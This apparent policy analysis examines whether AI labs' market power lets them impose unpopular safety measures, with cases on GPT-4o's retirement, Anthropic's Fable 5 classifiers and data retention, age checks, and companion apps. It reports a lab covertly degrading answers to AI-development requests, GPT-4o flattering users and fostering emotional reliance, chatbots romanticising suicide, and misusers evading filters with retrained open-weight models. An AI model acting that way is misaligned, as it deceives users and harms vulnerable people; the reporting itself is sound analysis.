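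How easily a business can change supplier depends on how deeply it has built a model into its systems. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is now part of the systems companies use to test and release software and of their procedures for complying with regulations, so a slightly better rival model would not displace it. But Ramp's economist wrote in May that OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply and that the cost of switching was "minimal".

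Both may be right about different customers. An engineer at a start-up can change tools in an afternoon, but a bank that has spent months approving a supplier can't switch that quickly. Ramp's data cover many start-ups and few large banks, so they probably overstate how readily customers change supplier.

Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which means that a group of existing customers, including those who have since left, now spends about nine times as much as it did a year earlier. Anthropic could have lost many customers without much effect on that total, so the figure doesn't show how readily they change supplier. A lab in this position can impose unpopular measures with fairly little loss of revenue, but only while its remaining customers are increasing their spending this quickly.

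A lab also keeps customers by leading in capability. Kharazian reports that the most capable models from OpenAI and Anthropic received 69.5 per cent of spending in October 2026, so businesses pay for the best models. But these leads do not last. Demirer and colleagues find that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each held the top position for roughly a year, and that the position has changed hands more often since spring 2024. PitchBook puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to twelve months.

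Prices are another sign that no lab has much power over its business customers. Ramp's businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 about six months later. Some of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, and the cost of running a model was probably falling too. But OpenAI and Anthropic also announced a series of price cuts, which they would have had less reason to make if their customers couldn't switch suppliers.

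### Open-weight models as a way out

Some business leaders expect cheap models to replace expensive ones. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Ramp's payment data show little such switching so far.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* looks at payments to platforms that offer many models, including Chinese and other open-weight ones. Among businesses that paid for AI, the share using such a platform rose from 4.5 per cent in January 2026 to 5.8 per cent in June and 6.4 per cent in August. Of the businesses that used one in June, 96.4 per cent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. The platform users spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, against about $11 for all businesses that paid for AI. They seem to use cheap models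 for some extra tasks and keep their main supplier.

Payments to these platforms are an imperfect measure of open-weight use, because some businesses use the platforms only to reach closed models and others may run open-weight models on their own computers. Still, most American businesses that could use much cheaper open-weight models have evidently not switched to them. For ordinary work, open-weight models therefore only weakly limit what a lab can impose. A law firm that dislikes having its conversations monitored is more likely to complain or try another closed model than to set up an open-weight one.

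Somebody who wants to build a weapon or run a large fraud has a much stronger reason to switch supplier than the average user does. He needs only one capable model that will help, so the average user's attachment to ChatGPT or Claude doesn't matter to him. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies that had hosted models on OpenRouter by December 2025, and 14 open-weight models that were each available from at least ten of them. If one host screens his requests, he can try another. With the right hardware, he can also run an open-weight model himself, retrained to stop refusing.

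He could remain the lab's customer, using a leading closed model for the harmless parts of his project, such as summarising published papers and fixing his code, and taking only the blocked questions to an open-weight model. The lab might never learn that its filter had failed.

How much harm a filter prevents therefore depends on how far the lab's model is ahead of the best unrestricted one. Suppose a novice has a 5 per cent chance of making a dangerous virus with the help of a lab's unfiltered model. The lab's filter reduces that risk by only one percentage point if the best open-weight model would give him a 4 per cent chance, but by three points if it would give him a 2 per cent chance. The lab might lose the same number of vaccine students in both cases.

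## Safety changes imposed by the largest AI labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have imposed unpopular measures on very large numbers of people since the summer of 2025. Some measures held despite loud protests, while others lasted about a day. OpenAI tried to withdraw one model and failed, then succeeded six months later, although its rivals had gained ground by then.

### The first removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that it stayed the default for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed the older models from consumer accounts. Willison noted that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5.

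OpenAI seemed well placed to remove GPT-4o. More than 700 million people had access to its new model, according to Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025), and no rival had a consumer product of that size. But within about a day, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, and to "watch usage to determine how long to support it". A few days later it was available again to everyone with a paid plan, as VentureBeat reported, and Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

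Nobody seems to have measured how many customers OpenAI lost in those few days. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) mentions cancellations but gives no count. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote "I'm done" and credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. The post got 10,000 upvotes, but people could upvote it without cancelling, so we can't tell how many of them also cancelled.

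*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27 per cent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, such as grief for a lost friend, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. One user had treated it as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

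Lai also found that 27.7 per cent of posts mentioning a loss of choice made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9 per cent of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made such demands. Expressions of grief were not clearly more common in these posts, so anger about losing a choice seems to be partly separate from sadness about losing the model. But people who write "forced" may be more inclined to talk about rights anyway, and 31 posts is a very small sample. All the posts came from 381 accounts, which cannot represent hundreds of millions of users.

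Few of the posts were about moving to another company's chatbot. Lai suggests that users thought their companions existed only inside ChatGPT. One user wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." By the reasoning about captive users, OpenAI should have had little to fear from these people, since no competitor could offer them the same companion.

However, retiring a model removes a reason users had to stay. A user's attachment to GPT-4o keeps her with OpenAI only while OpenAI offers that model. Once it is gone, ChatGPT still has her saved conversations, but a rival's unfamiliar model may be no worse for her than OpenAI's. A virus filter, by contrast, leaves most of what she values in place. A lab may therefore have less power to retire a well-liked model than its users' loyalty suggests.

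### Why the second removal held

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was using GPT-4o | Most people, by default | Paying users who selected it |
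| Replacement | GPT-5, released that day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable tone |
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Result | Restored for paying users | Not restored in ChatGPT |

The protests were larger the second time, at least by number of posts. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and daily activity peaked around the February retirement. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, almost ten per account. OpenAI still went ahead with the retirement, which fits the earlier point that the number of complaints is a poor guide to what a firm will lose.

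The 0.1 per cent still using GPT-4o would be 800,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users Altman had reported in October. Most ChatGPT users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, for example, and OpenAI's figure counted everyone, then 2 per cent of those who could choose GPT-4o still chose it every day. People who went back to it once a week would add to that share.

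Even so, OpenAI had far less at stake than in August. Most people had spent six months with newer models, and many who had complained at first had presumably got used to them. Those who had not could at least make the new model friendlier in its settings. OpenAI had in effect let people opt out until few still did. A lab with close rivals could do the same, since this approach depends more on patience and a decent replacement than on market share.

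These factors all changed together, so it is hard to say which mattered most. But greater market power is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic had been winning business customers since late 2025 and Google's chatbot was an obvious alternative for everyone else.

Wu found that only 2.3 per cent of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's model or an older version of GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 28 per cent said that nothing else was equivalent. Neither figure measures how many people left, since people who quietly switch to Gemini have no reason to post about it. Wu also used a language model to sort the posts, and its mistakes could affect the smaller categories. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid OpenAI was nearly the same in March as in January, but few of those businesses had relied on GPT-4o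 for companionship.

Some users could also keep a version of GPT-4o without leaving OpenAI. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could still connect their own software to GPT-4o, and business customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April. But Wu notes that four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest version that developers could rely on not to change dated from November 2024.

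### How far safety was the motive

There is some evidence that OpenAI retired GPT-4o for safety reasons. In April 2025, OpenAI had reversed an update that made the model flatter users too much. When discussing its safety work on ChatGPT, it said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". A member of its technical staff, who posts as roon, later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, the protests against GPT-4o's retirement were a sign of this danger.

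When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January, it cited low usage and a wish to concentrate on the models most people use, not safety. It also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses". It retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on the same day, although nobody was campaigning about people's attachment to those models. OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to developers, which it would have had a reason to stop doing if it had thought the model seriously dangerous. The retirement probably had some safety benefit, but OpenAI might well have gone ahead without one.

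In September 2025, OpenAI introduced a measure that was more clearly about safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation if the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. A subscriber who had chosen GPT-4o to talk about her divorce might therefore get an answer from GPT-5. Wu classified about 8 per cent of the posts as mainly about such interventions, which users often blamed for making the model more rigid.

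This switching and any reduction in emotional reliance protect the person in the conversation, so they don't show whether OpenAI would annoy its customers to protect strangers. We need a case like the virus filter to show that, and Anthropic has provided one.

### Fable 5 and biology

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks or maintain critical software, because it considered the model too dangerous to sell to everyone. On 9 June it released a successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two models are the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has classifiers that restrict what it will do.

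The classifiers screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. More than 95 per cent of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no fallback, but the classifiers flagged almost every question biologists asked about their subject.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it widened the restrictions because it was worried about well-resourced groups who could disguise dangerous research as ordinary work, and because its models had become much better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help somebody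 design a dangerous one. Anthropic's new models did better than systems built for working with proteins, even though nobody had trained them for the task.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make the filter so broad. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) estimates that building a more precise filter before launch would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 to programmers and lawyers straight away, though it made the model less useful to biologists. The case is therefore weaker evidence that the lab would sacrifice revenue for safety, since the filter probably brought revenue forward.

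Anthropic was not a dominant firm at the time. It had slightly more paying American business customers than OpenAI, but far fewer consumers. It did lead in capability, however. Its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models.

That lead made the fallback easier to accept. Suppose the vaccine student would value a biology answer from Fable 5 at $10, one from Opus 4.8 at $7 and one from the best rival model at $7.50. If Fable 5 refused to answer, she would gain $7.50 by switching to the rival. With the fallback, she would gain only 50 cents, which may not be worth a new subscription. She also keeps Fable 5 for her programming, which the filters don't affect. A lab whose second-best model is almost as good as its rivals' best can therefore block a lot before users have much reason to leave.

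Users complained, but the restriction stayed until 7 August, when Anthropic introduced a more accurate classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret a blood test or help with biology homework. The vaccine student gained much less, because the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Her alternative is a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser restrictions. Anthropic still takes this approach with *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which it offers only to vetted organisations.

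In its August update, Anthropic narrowed the filter, as it had said from the start it would, by rewriting the classifier's rules to let through questions that were almost certainly harmless. The update was not a retreat, but Anthropic says only that the new classifier "generally" catches dangerous questions, and it doesn't publish a figure for how many more get past it than got past the old one.

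The case is also weak evidence of how many customers a lab loses over such a filter. Fable 5 was expensive, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic planned to charge subscribers extra for it after two weeks. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone in response to a US government order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that it came back on 1 July with additional restrictions on cybersecurity, and that some users soon complained that it blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions. Customers could use Fable 5 on only about 40 of the 59 days between its launch and the August update.

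Biologists' alternatives to Anthropic's models changed over the same period. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners, but OpenAI released them more widely in July. Anthropic kept its biology filter for several weeks after this strong competitor appeared. The share of businesses in Ramp's data that paid Anthropic rose slightly over the summer, so any loss of biologists was too small to be visible in that data. The data would not include a university laboratory that cancelled its subscription.

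Anthropic could also withstand losing some customers. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on helping people develop advanced AI, such as by building the systems that train large models. When this restriction applied, Fable 5 gave worse answers by design, and users got no notice. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, which reports safety tests, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

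Researchers found the paragraph within hours and accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that by the next day the company had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology requests already did.

Anthropic explained, as quoted in Willison (2026), that a visible safeguard must be very robust, and so takes longer to build, because people can probe it until they find a way around it. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it flags fewer harmless requests by mistake. This is a reasonable technical argument. After the reversal, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

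But hiding the restriction affected many more people than the 0.03 per cent. If Fable 5 answers three of 10,000 requests badly on purpose, and another 500 badly because the problems are hard, none of those 503 users can tell whether the restriction caused their poor answer. A researcher who gets poor code may waste a week looking for her own mistake, or conclude that a promising idea doesn't work. A visible fallback would irritate her, but she would know to ask someone else.

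Anthropic introduced both restrictions on the same day with the same model, so its lead over rivals cannot explain why it quickly changed one and kept the other. The obvious difference is openness, since biologists knew when they had triggered the filter and could plan around it. Anthropic also gave up very little, because it kept the restriction on AI development and changed only its secrecy. Lifting the biology filter, by contrast, would have risked a catastrophe by Anthropic's own account. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals altogether would have been much better.

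Anthropic's lead was apparently large enough for it to impose both restrictions, but not to hide one of them. The protesters' identity may also have mattered. AI researchers and developers recommend models to their employers and have large audiences online. Some of the critics were safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

### The charge of monopoly

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the hidden limit strengthened the case that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research while hampering anyone else who tried to do the same. He expected the frontier to advance anyway and power to become more concentrated. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science".

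Howard's objection is hard to answer. If help with AI development is dangerous, it is presumably dangerous inside Anthropic too, unless the company trusts itself more than everyone else. A restriction that applies to outsiders but not to the lab resembles AT&T's ban on other companies' attachments. The filter against distillation could likewise protect both the public and Anthropic's sales. Anthropic argues, correctly, that a copied model could spread dangerous abilities without safeguards, but the copy would also compete with Claude.

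On the other hand, the limit would have been a poor way to build a monopoly. OpenAI and Google have their own strong models to help with their research, so it would barely have affected them. It hindered academics and small companies most, and they were unlikely to overtake Anthropic soon. The biology filter is even harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic sells to drug companies and regards biology as one of the most valuable uses of AI, and the filter sent many of those customers to a weaker model.

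A lab's lead allows it to impose a filter without losing many customers, and slowing other people's research may help preserve that lead. A lab that sincerely cares about safety could therefore convince itself that restricting competitors benefits the public. Outsiders cannot see the lab's motives, but they can ask whether a restriction has any downside for the lab and whether the lab also follows it.

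### Keeping and reading conversations

Business customers of Fable 5 had to accept that Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that comes through another company's cloud service. Anthropic keeps these records to catch attacks that no single request reveals. For example, someone planning a cyberattack might ask twenty innocent-looking questions over a week. A classifier that reads them one at a time could let them all through, but a record of the whole week may make the plan obvious. The records also help Anthropic find harmless requests that it blocked by mistake.

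Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A law firm may still dislike the rule because the firm must keep its clients' documents confidential. The rule mainly benefits potential victims of misuse, so it is a fairly clear case of a lab inconveniencing paying customers to protect other people.

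The new rule may also have cost Anthropic some business, since Ramp's economist partly blamed it for Fable 5's disappointing uptake. That is the closest thing to a measured cost for any of these changes. Customers who objected could stay with Anthropic by using its less capable models, which the rule didn't cover. Using those models will become less attractive over time, because the rule also applies to future models at or above the same capability level, so a firm that avoids it will fall further behind.

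Consumers face a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic runs a classifier over conversations on Claude.ai to look for signs of suicide risk, and shows a banner with helpline details when it finds them. The conversation can continue, so a novelist wrongly flagged for writing a sad chapter loses very little. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) goes much further, allowing the company to monitor use and to limit or end the access of anyone it suspects of breaking the rules. Few people choose a chatbot based on such policies, so monitoring is probably easier to impose than visible refusals, although labs should expect someone to read the policies after the Fable 5 affair.

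### Checking ages and identities

Anthropic has long restricted Claude to adults. For most people this meant ticking a box to confirm they were 18 or older, but enforcement has become stricter. In December 2025 the company said that its classifiers flagged users who mentioned being under 18, and that it closed accounts it confirmed belonged to minors. It was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs that a user was underage.

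Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, dated May 2026, describes how adults can recover an account the company closed because it suspected they were minors. They can let an outside firm, Yoti, estimate their age from a selfie, or they can show Yoti an identity document. Anthropic learns only whether they passed.

Such a check matters because automatic guesses about age will often be wrong. On a service with a million users, of whom 2 per cent are minors, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the adults would flag 18,000 minors and 9,800 adults. If flagged users had no way to prove their age, more than a third of the people who lost their accounts would be adults. A check that takes a few minutes would let most of those adults keep their accounts.

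In April, Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or driving licence through a company called Persona, and it added the practice to its privacy policy in June. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes the anger that followed. Researchers had found that Persona compared people's biometric data with government watchlists, and the chat service Discord had abandoned its plan to use the company. Some people also suspected that Anthropic wanted to identify foreigners, because the government had just ordered it to keep them away from its newest models. Anthropic denied any connection, and it had planned the checks before the order.

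An Anthropic spokesperson said the ID checks applied only to a small number of flagged accounts, whose owners could use them to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, also lists attempts to use certain capabilities and routine checks as possible reasons for a request. The policy covers the free plan and the two individual paid plans but not business subscriptions, Techzine reports. Anthropic therefore exempted the customers who bring in most of its revenue, though it may also have assumed that employers already know who their staff are.

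Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some users may respond by moving to other services, but none of these reports counts how many did. One user on X told Anthropic that he planned to stop using Claude over its ties to Persona, but OpenAI is also a Persona customer.

Other labs were tightening their rules for minors at about the same time. OpenAI had introduced a system in most markets that predicts whether a user is under 18, and heise online's *Youth protection* describes how OpenAI changed ChatGPT's intended behaviour towards teenagers. New laws in several American states and other countries also pushed companies to check ages, according to the Miami Herald. An adult who resents proving her age may therefore find that another chatbot also requires proof. In this case, customers have fewer alternatives because several companies are making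 similar changes under similar legal pressure, which can happen without any lab being dominant.

Anthropic and OpenAI still treat teenagers very differently. A 16-year-old whom Anthropic removes from Claude can still use ChatGPT, though OpenAI restricts what he sees. Anthropic probably loses little money by turning him away, because it earns most of its revenue from businesses. OpenAI depends more on consumers. It has combined age prediction with a promise of more freedom for adults, so its older users get something in return for the inconvenience.

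## Safety changes imposed by small AI companies

Three small companies that offered chatbots for stories and companionship made safety changes that many of their users hated. If market power makes such changes possible, a small company with close rivals should avoid them, or reverse them once users protest, because it could less easily withstand losing customers than OpenAI or Anthropic. But all three companies were under outside pressure at the time.

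### AI Dungeon and its supplier

AI Dungeon is a game in which the player types what their character does and a language model writes what happens next. The start-up Latitude launched it in late 2019, and it had more than a million players within two months, according to Utah Business. It later ran on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's most powerful model at the time.

In April 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players of Latitude's game were getting it to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, according to a Wired report in the AI Incident Database. Two months earlier, Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, had told Utah Business that the company did not intend to police its players' stories.

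According to Latitude's own account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company agreed with OpenAI's ban on such content but had to either build a filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked ordinary sex and fantasy violence. OpenAI was its only supplier of language models, and "the risk of getting shut down was real". Latitude built its own filter in a hurry.

The filter went live on 26 April without announcement and soon flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Moderators read private stories, and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. Latitude said many players were not to blame for the offending text. Its training data and OpenAI's underlying model both contained unsafe material, so the game sometimes produced unsafe scenes unprompted.

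Players responded with bad reviews, and the game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Many accepted a ban on sexual content about children but feared that Latitude would later forbid other things, and they did not want strangers reading their stories.

Latitude went ahead because it needed OpenAI more than it needed the players who objected. If the filter would drive away 20 per cent of its players and losing GPT-3 would drive away 60 per cent, for example, Latitude would add the filter however angry the 20 per cent were. A company with its own equally good model could have refused. The case supports the argument that market power makes safety changes easier to impose, but OpenAI held that power. Latitude was in much the same position as itch.io when the payment companies objected to its adult games.

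When Latitude turned on its filter, players had no comparable game to move to. Within days, more than 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a new storytelling service that had not yet released a test version. NovelAI planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-weight model with at most 2.7 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It opened to the public in June, seven weeks after the filter appeared.

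Those 6,000 people were less than 1 per cent of the million players AI Dungeon once had, and joining a chat server is free, so we can't tell how many customers Latitude lost. But some players were evidently willing to consider a much weaker model to avoid the filter. OpenAI also had no control over how people used GPT-Neo, so it could not enforce its ban on players who switched to that model.

In August, Latitude and OpenAI agreed on a fallback for requests that OpenAI's filter flagged. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* explains that Latitude would use one of its own models to answer them, more slowly, instead of blocking the player. That month, Latitude also stopped having staff read private stories, its most intrusive form of enforcement, but it kept the ban on sexual content about children.

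Latitude later changed its main supplier and stopped depending on any single one. A lab that forces a rule on the companies that use its models gives them a reason to reduce their dependence on it, and each company that does so makes the lab's next rule harder to impose.

### Replika's change of personality

Replika is a companion chatbot made by the company Luka. Paying users could treat it as a romantic partner, and many used it for erotic role-play. In early February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere.

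The order applied only to Italy, so Luka did not have to remove the feature worldwide. It may have expected other regulators to follow, or wanted the change anyway. In late March it restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

De Freitas and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied why the removal upset users so much and found that many felt their companion had become someone else. Users who felt this more strongly tended to mourn the old companion more and value the new one less.

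In one of several experiments, the researchers also recruited 418 people through the survey website Prolific and kept the 302 who had used a companion app. They asked each person to imagine an update to their own companion. One group read that the companion would think and act as before, another that it would use much more sophisticated language, and a third that the update would affect the relationship itself. Everyone then answered two questions each about mourning, loss of value and whether the companion was still the same. Together, the paper's studies suggest that the more people think an update has replaced their companion, the more they grieve.

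This experiment used imagined updates and did not measure whether anyone would cancel a subscription, but its results help explain Luka's difficulty. The users felt closer to their companions than to their best human friends, so they should have been very reluctant to switch to a rival's chatbot. But as with GPT-4o, that attachment could not help the company change the companions they were attached to.

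Luka's compromise restored erotic role-play to the Replika users who had lost it. New customers had never had the feature, so they had less to miss, although they could still choose a competitor that offered it. But the date someone joined is a poor guide to whether that person is a child or emotionally fragile, so the compromise did more to appease the users most likely to complain than to protect those most at risk.

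A sudden safety change can also hurt users. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions that tracked users' feelings through Reddit posts. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions, and several of these reactions were worse where users had little support during the transition. People who post on Reddit may be unusually upset, and some of the disruptions may have had nothing to do with safety. Still, a company that removes a feature to protect vulnerable users has good reason to warn them first.

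### Character.AI's ban on teenagers

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters, and it was popular with children from the start. The company said the service was safe for users aged 13 and over. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after months of intimate conversations with its chatbots. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts that soon after the lawsuit she found characters on the site that romanticised suicide. One tried to talk her team out of contacting a suicide hotline.

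A year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats by 25 November 2025, though they could still make videos and stories with the characters. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks. According to Fortune (2025), the company gave questions from regulators as one reason for the change, and it also introduced a new system for checking ages.

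Character.AI's legal trouble continued after the ban. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle several cases, including two over teenagers' suicides, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. The next day Kentucky became the first state to sue a company over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

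Based on the available figures, the ban does not seem to have ruined the company, although the company gave up some of its keenest users and failed within a year.

About 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to people who had said they were under 18, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. That is about a tenth of the more than 21.6 million American accounts reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The true share was probably higher, since children can lie about their age. The adult users were young too. Similarweb data in Sherwood News put 52 per cent of the site's American visitors between 18 and 24, twice ChatGPT's share, without counting under-18s separately.

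Before the ban, Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users. In October 2026 its chief executive, Colin Adams, told the bankruptcy court that it had about 12 million. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that Adams did not say whether that count was from before or after the ban. If the two figures are comparable, the service lost about 8 million users. If minors made up a tenth of the original 20 million, the ban would directly explain about 2 million of the lost users.

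Adults had other reasons to leave. By May 2026 Character.AI had added advertisements, usage limits, new filters and age checks, and had replaced several well-liked models with one that a user called "lobotomized". 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes Reddit forums devoted to finding alternatives or resisting the changes. Some of the changes were safety measures and others saved money, but they arrived too close together to separate their effects. The ban on teenagers also annoyed some adults because of the age checks.

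The company's revenue still rose. The table compares its monthly finances before and after the ban. The total revenue figure for July 2025 is an estimate by Sacra, and the other figures come from press reports of Adams's court declaration.

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $0.5 million (July 2025) | $2.5 million (August 2026) |
| Total revenue | About $2.5 million (July 2025) | $5.3 million (August 2026) |
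| Computing costs | $10 million (2025 average) | $7 million (January to August 2026 average) |

Revenue might have risen further without the ban. But Character.AI was spending more on computing alone than it earned from its users, so losing some of them also saved it money. If minors would otherwise have provided a tenth of its revenue and used a tenth of its computing power, the ban would have cost it about $0.6 million a month in revenue and saved about $0.8 million in computing. Even if the company had to pay for the same computers anyway and saved nothing, the ban would account for only about 7 per cent of its monthly loss of $8 million to $9 million.

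Character.AI was also losing money before the ban. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites computing costs of $13.8 million a month in 2024 and subscription revenue of only about $0.6 million that January. Garcia did not sue until October. The company later cut costs by using cheaper chips and adapting open-weight models instead of building its own, but costs still far exceeded revenue.

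Legal costs added to Character.ai's problems, but it is unclear by how much. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without separating their effects. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company admitted in court filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. The lawsuits may have done most of their damage by putting off investors, since a company losing $8 million a month must keep raising money. The ban may also have hurt more than the monthly figures suggest if it made investors expect less growth, but it may have reassured them that there would be fewer lawsuits.

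Competition probably mattered too, because it limited what the company could charge. Character.AI's subscription cost $9.99 a month in 2025. Closing the gap in August 2026 with subscriptions alone would have taken about four times as much subscription revenue, or a price of about $40 a month if no subscribers left and nothing else changed. Few users would have paid that when they could choose other companion apps. The market itself was growing quickly, with companion apps earning $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

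The ban may outlast Character.AI. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it said that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would otherwise wind it down. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to deal with child safety and age checks.

### Whether a small company can keep a measure in place

Small companies, like the large labs, have imposed unpopular measures, but usually when a supplier, a regulator or the threat of a court case left them little choice. It is less clear whether they can keep them in place. Latitude softened its enforcement within four months, and Luka reversed its change for existing users within two. Character.AI kept its ban but went bankrupt less than a year later, so we can't know whether it would have kept it while competitors still welcomed teenagers.

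These three cases are a biased sample, like the famous cases from other industries, because a small company that decides against a filter for fear of losing customers attracts no attention.

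## Labs' written commitments and pressure from governments

Latitude, Luka and Character.AI made most of their safety changes under outside pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom, and each has published a policy on what it will do before it builds or releases a dangerous model. Both policies let the lab take fewer precautions if its competitors take fewer. The policies are therefore some evidence of how much the labs think competition limits them, or at least of how much they want the public to think it does.

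### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's policy is its *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 version requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking. OpenAI may relax these requirements if another lab releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only on four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that the other lab has done this.
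2. It judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other lab's.

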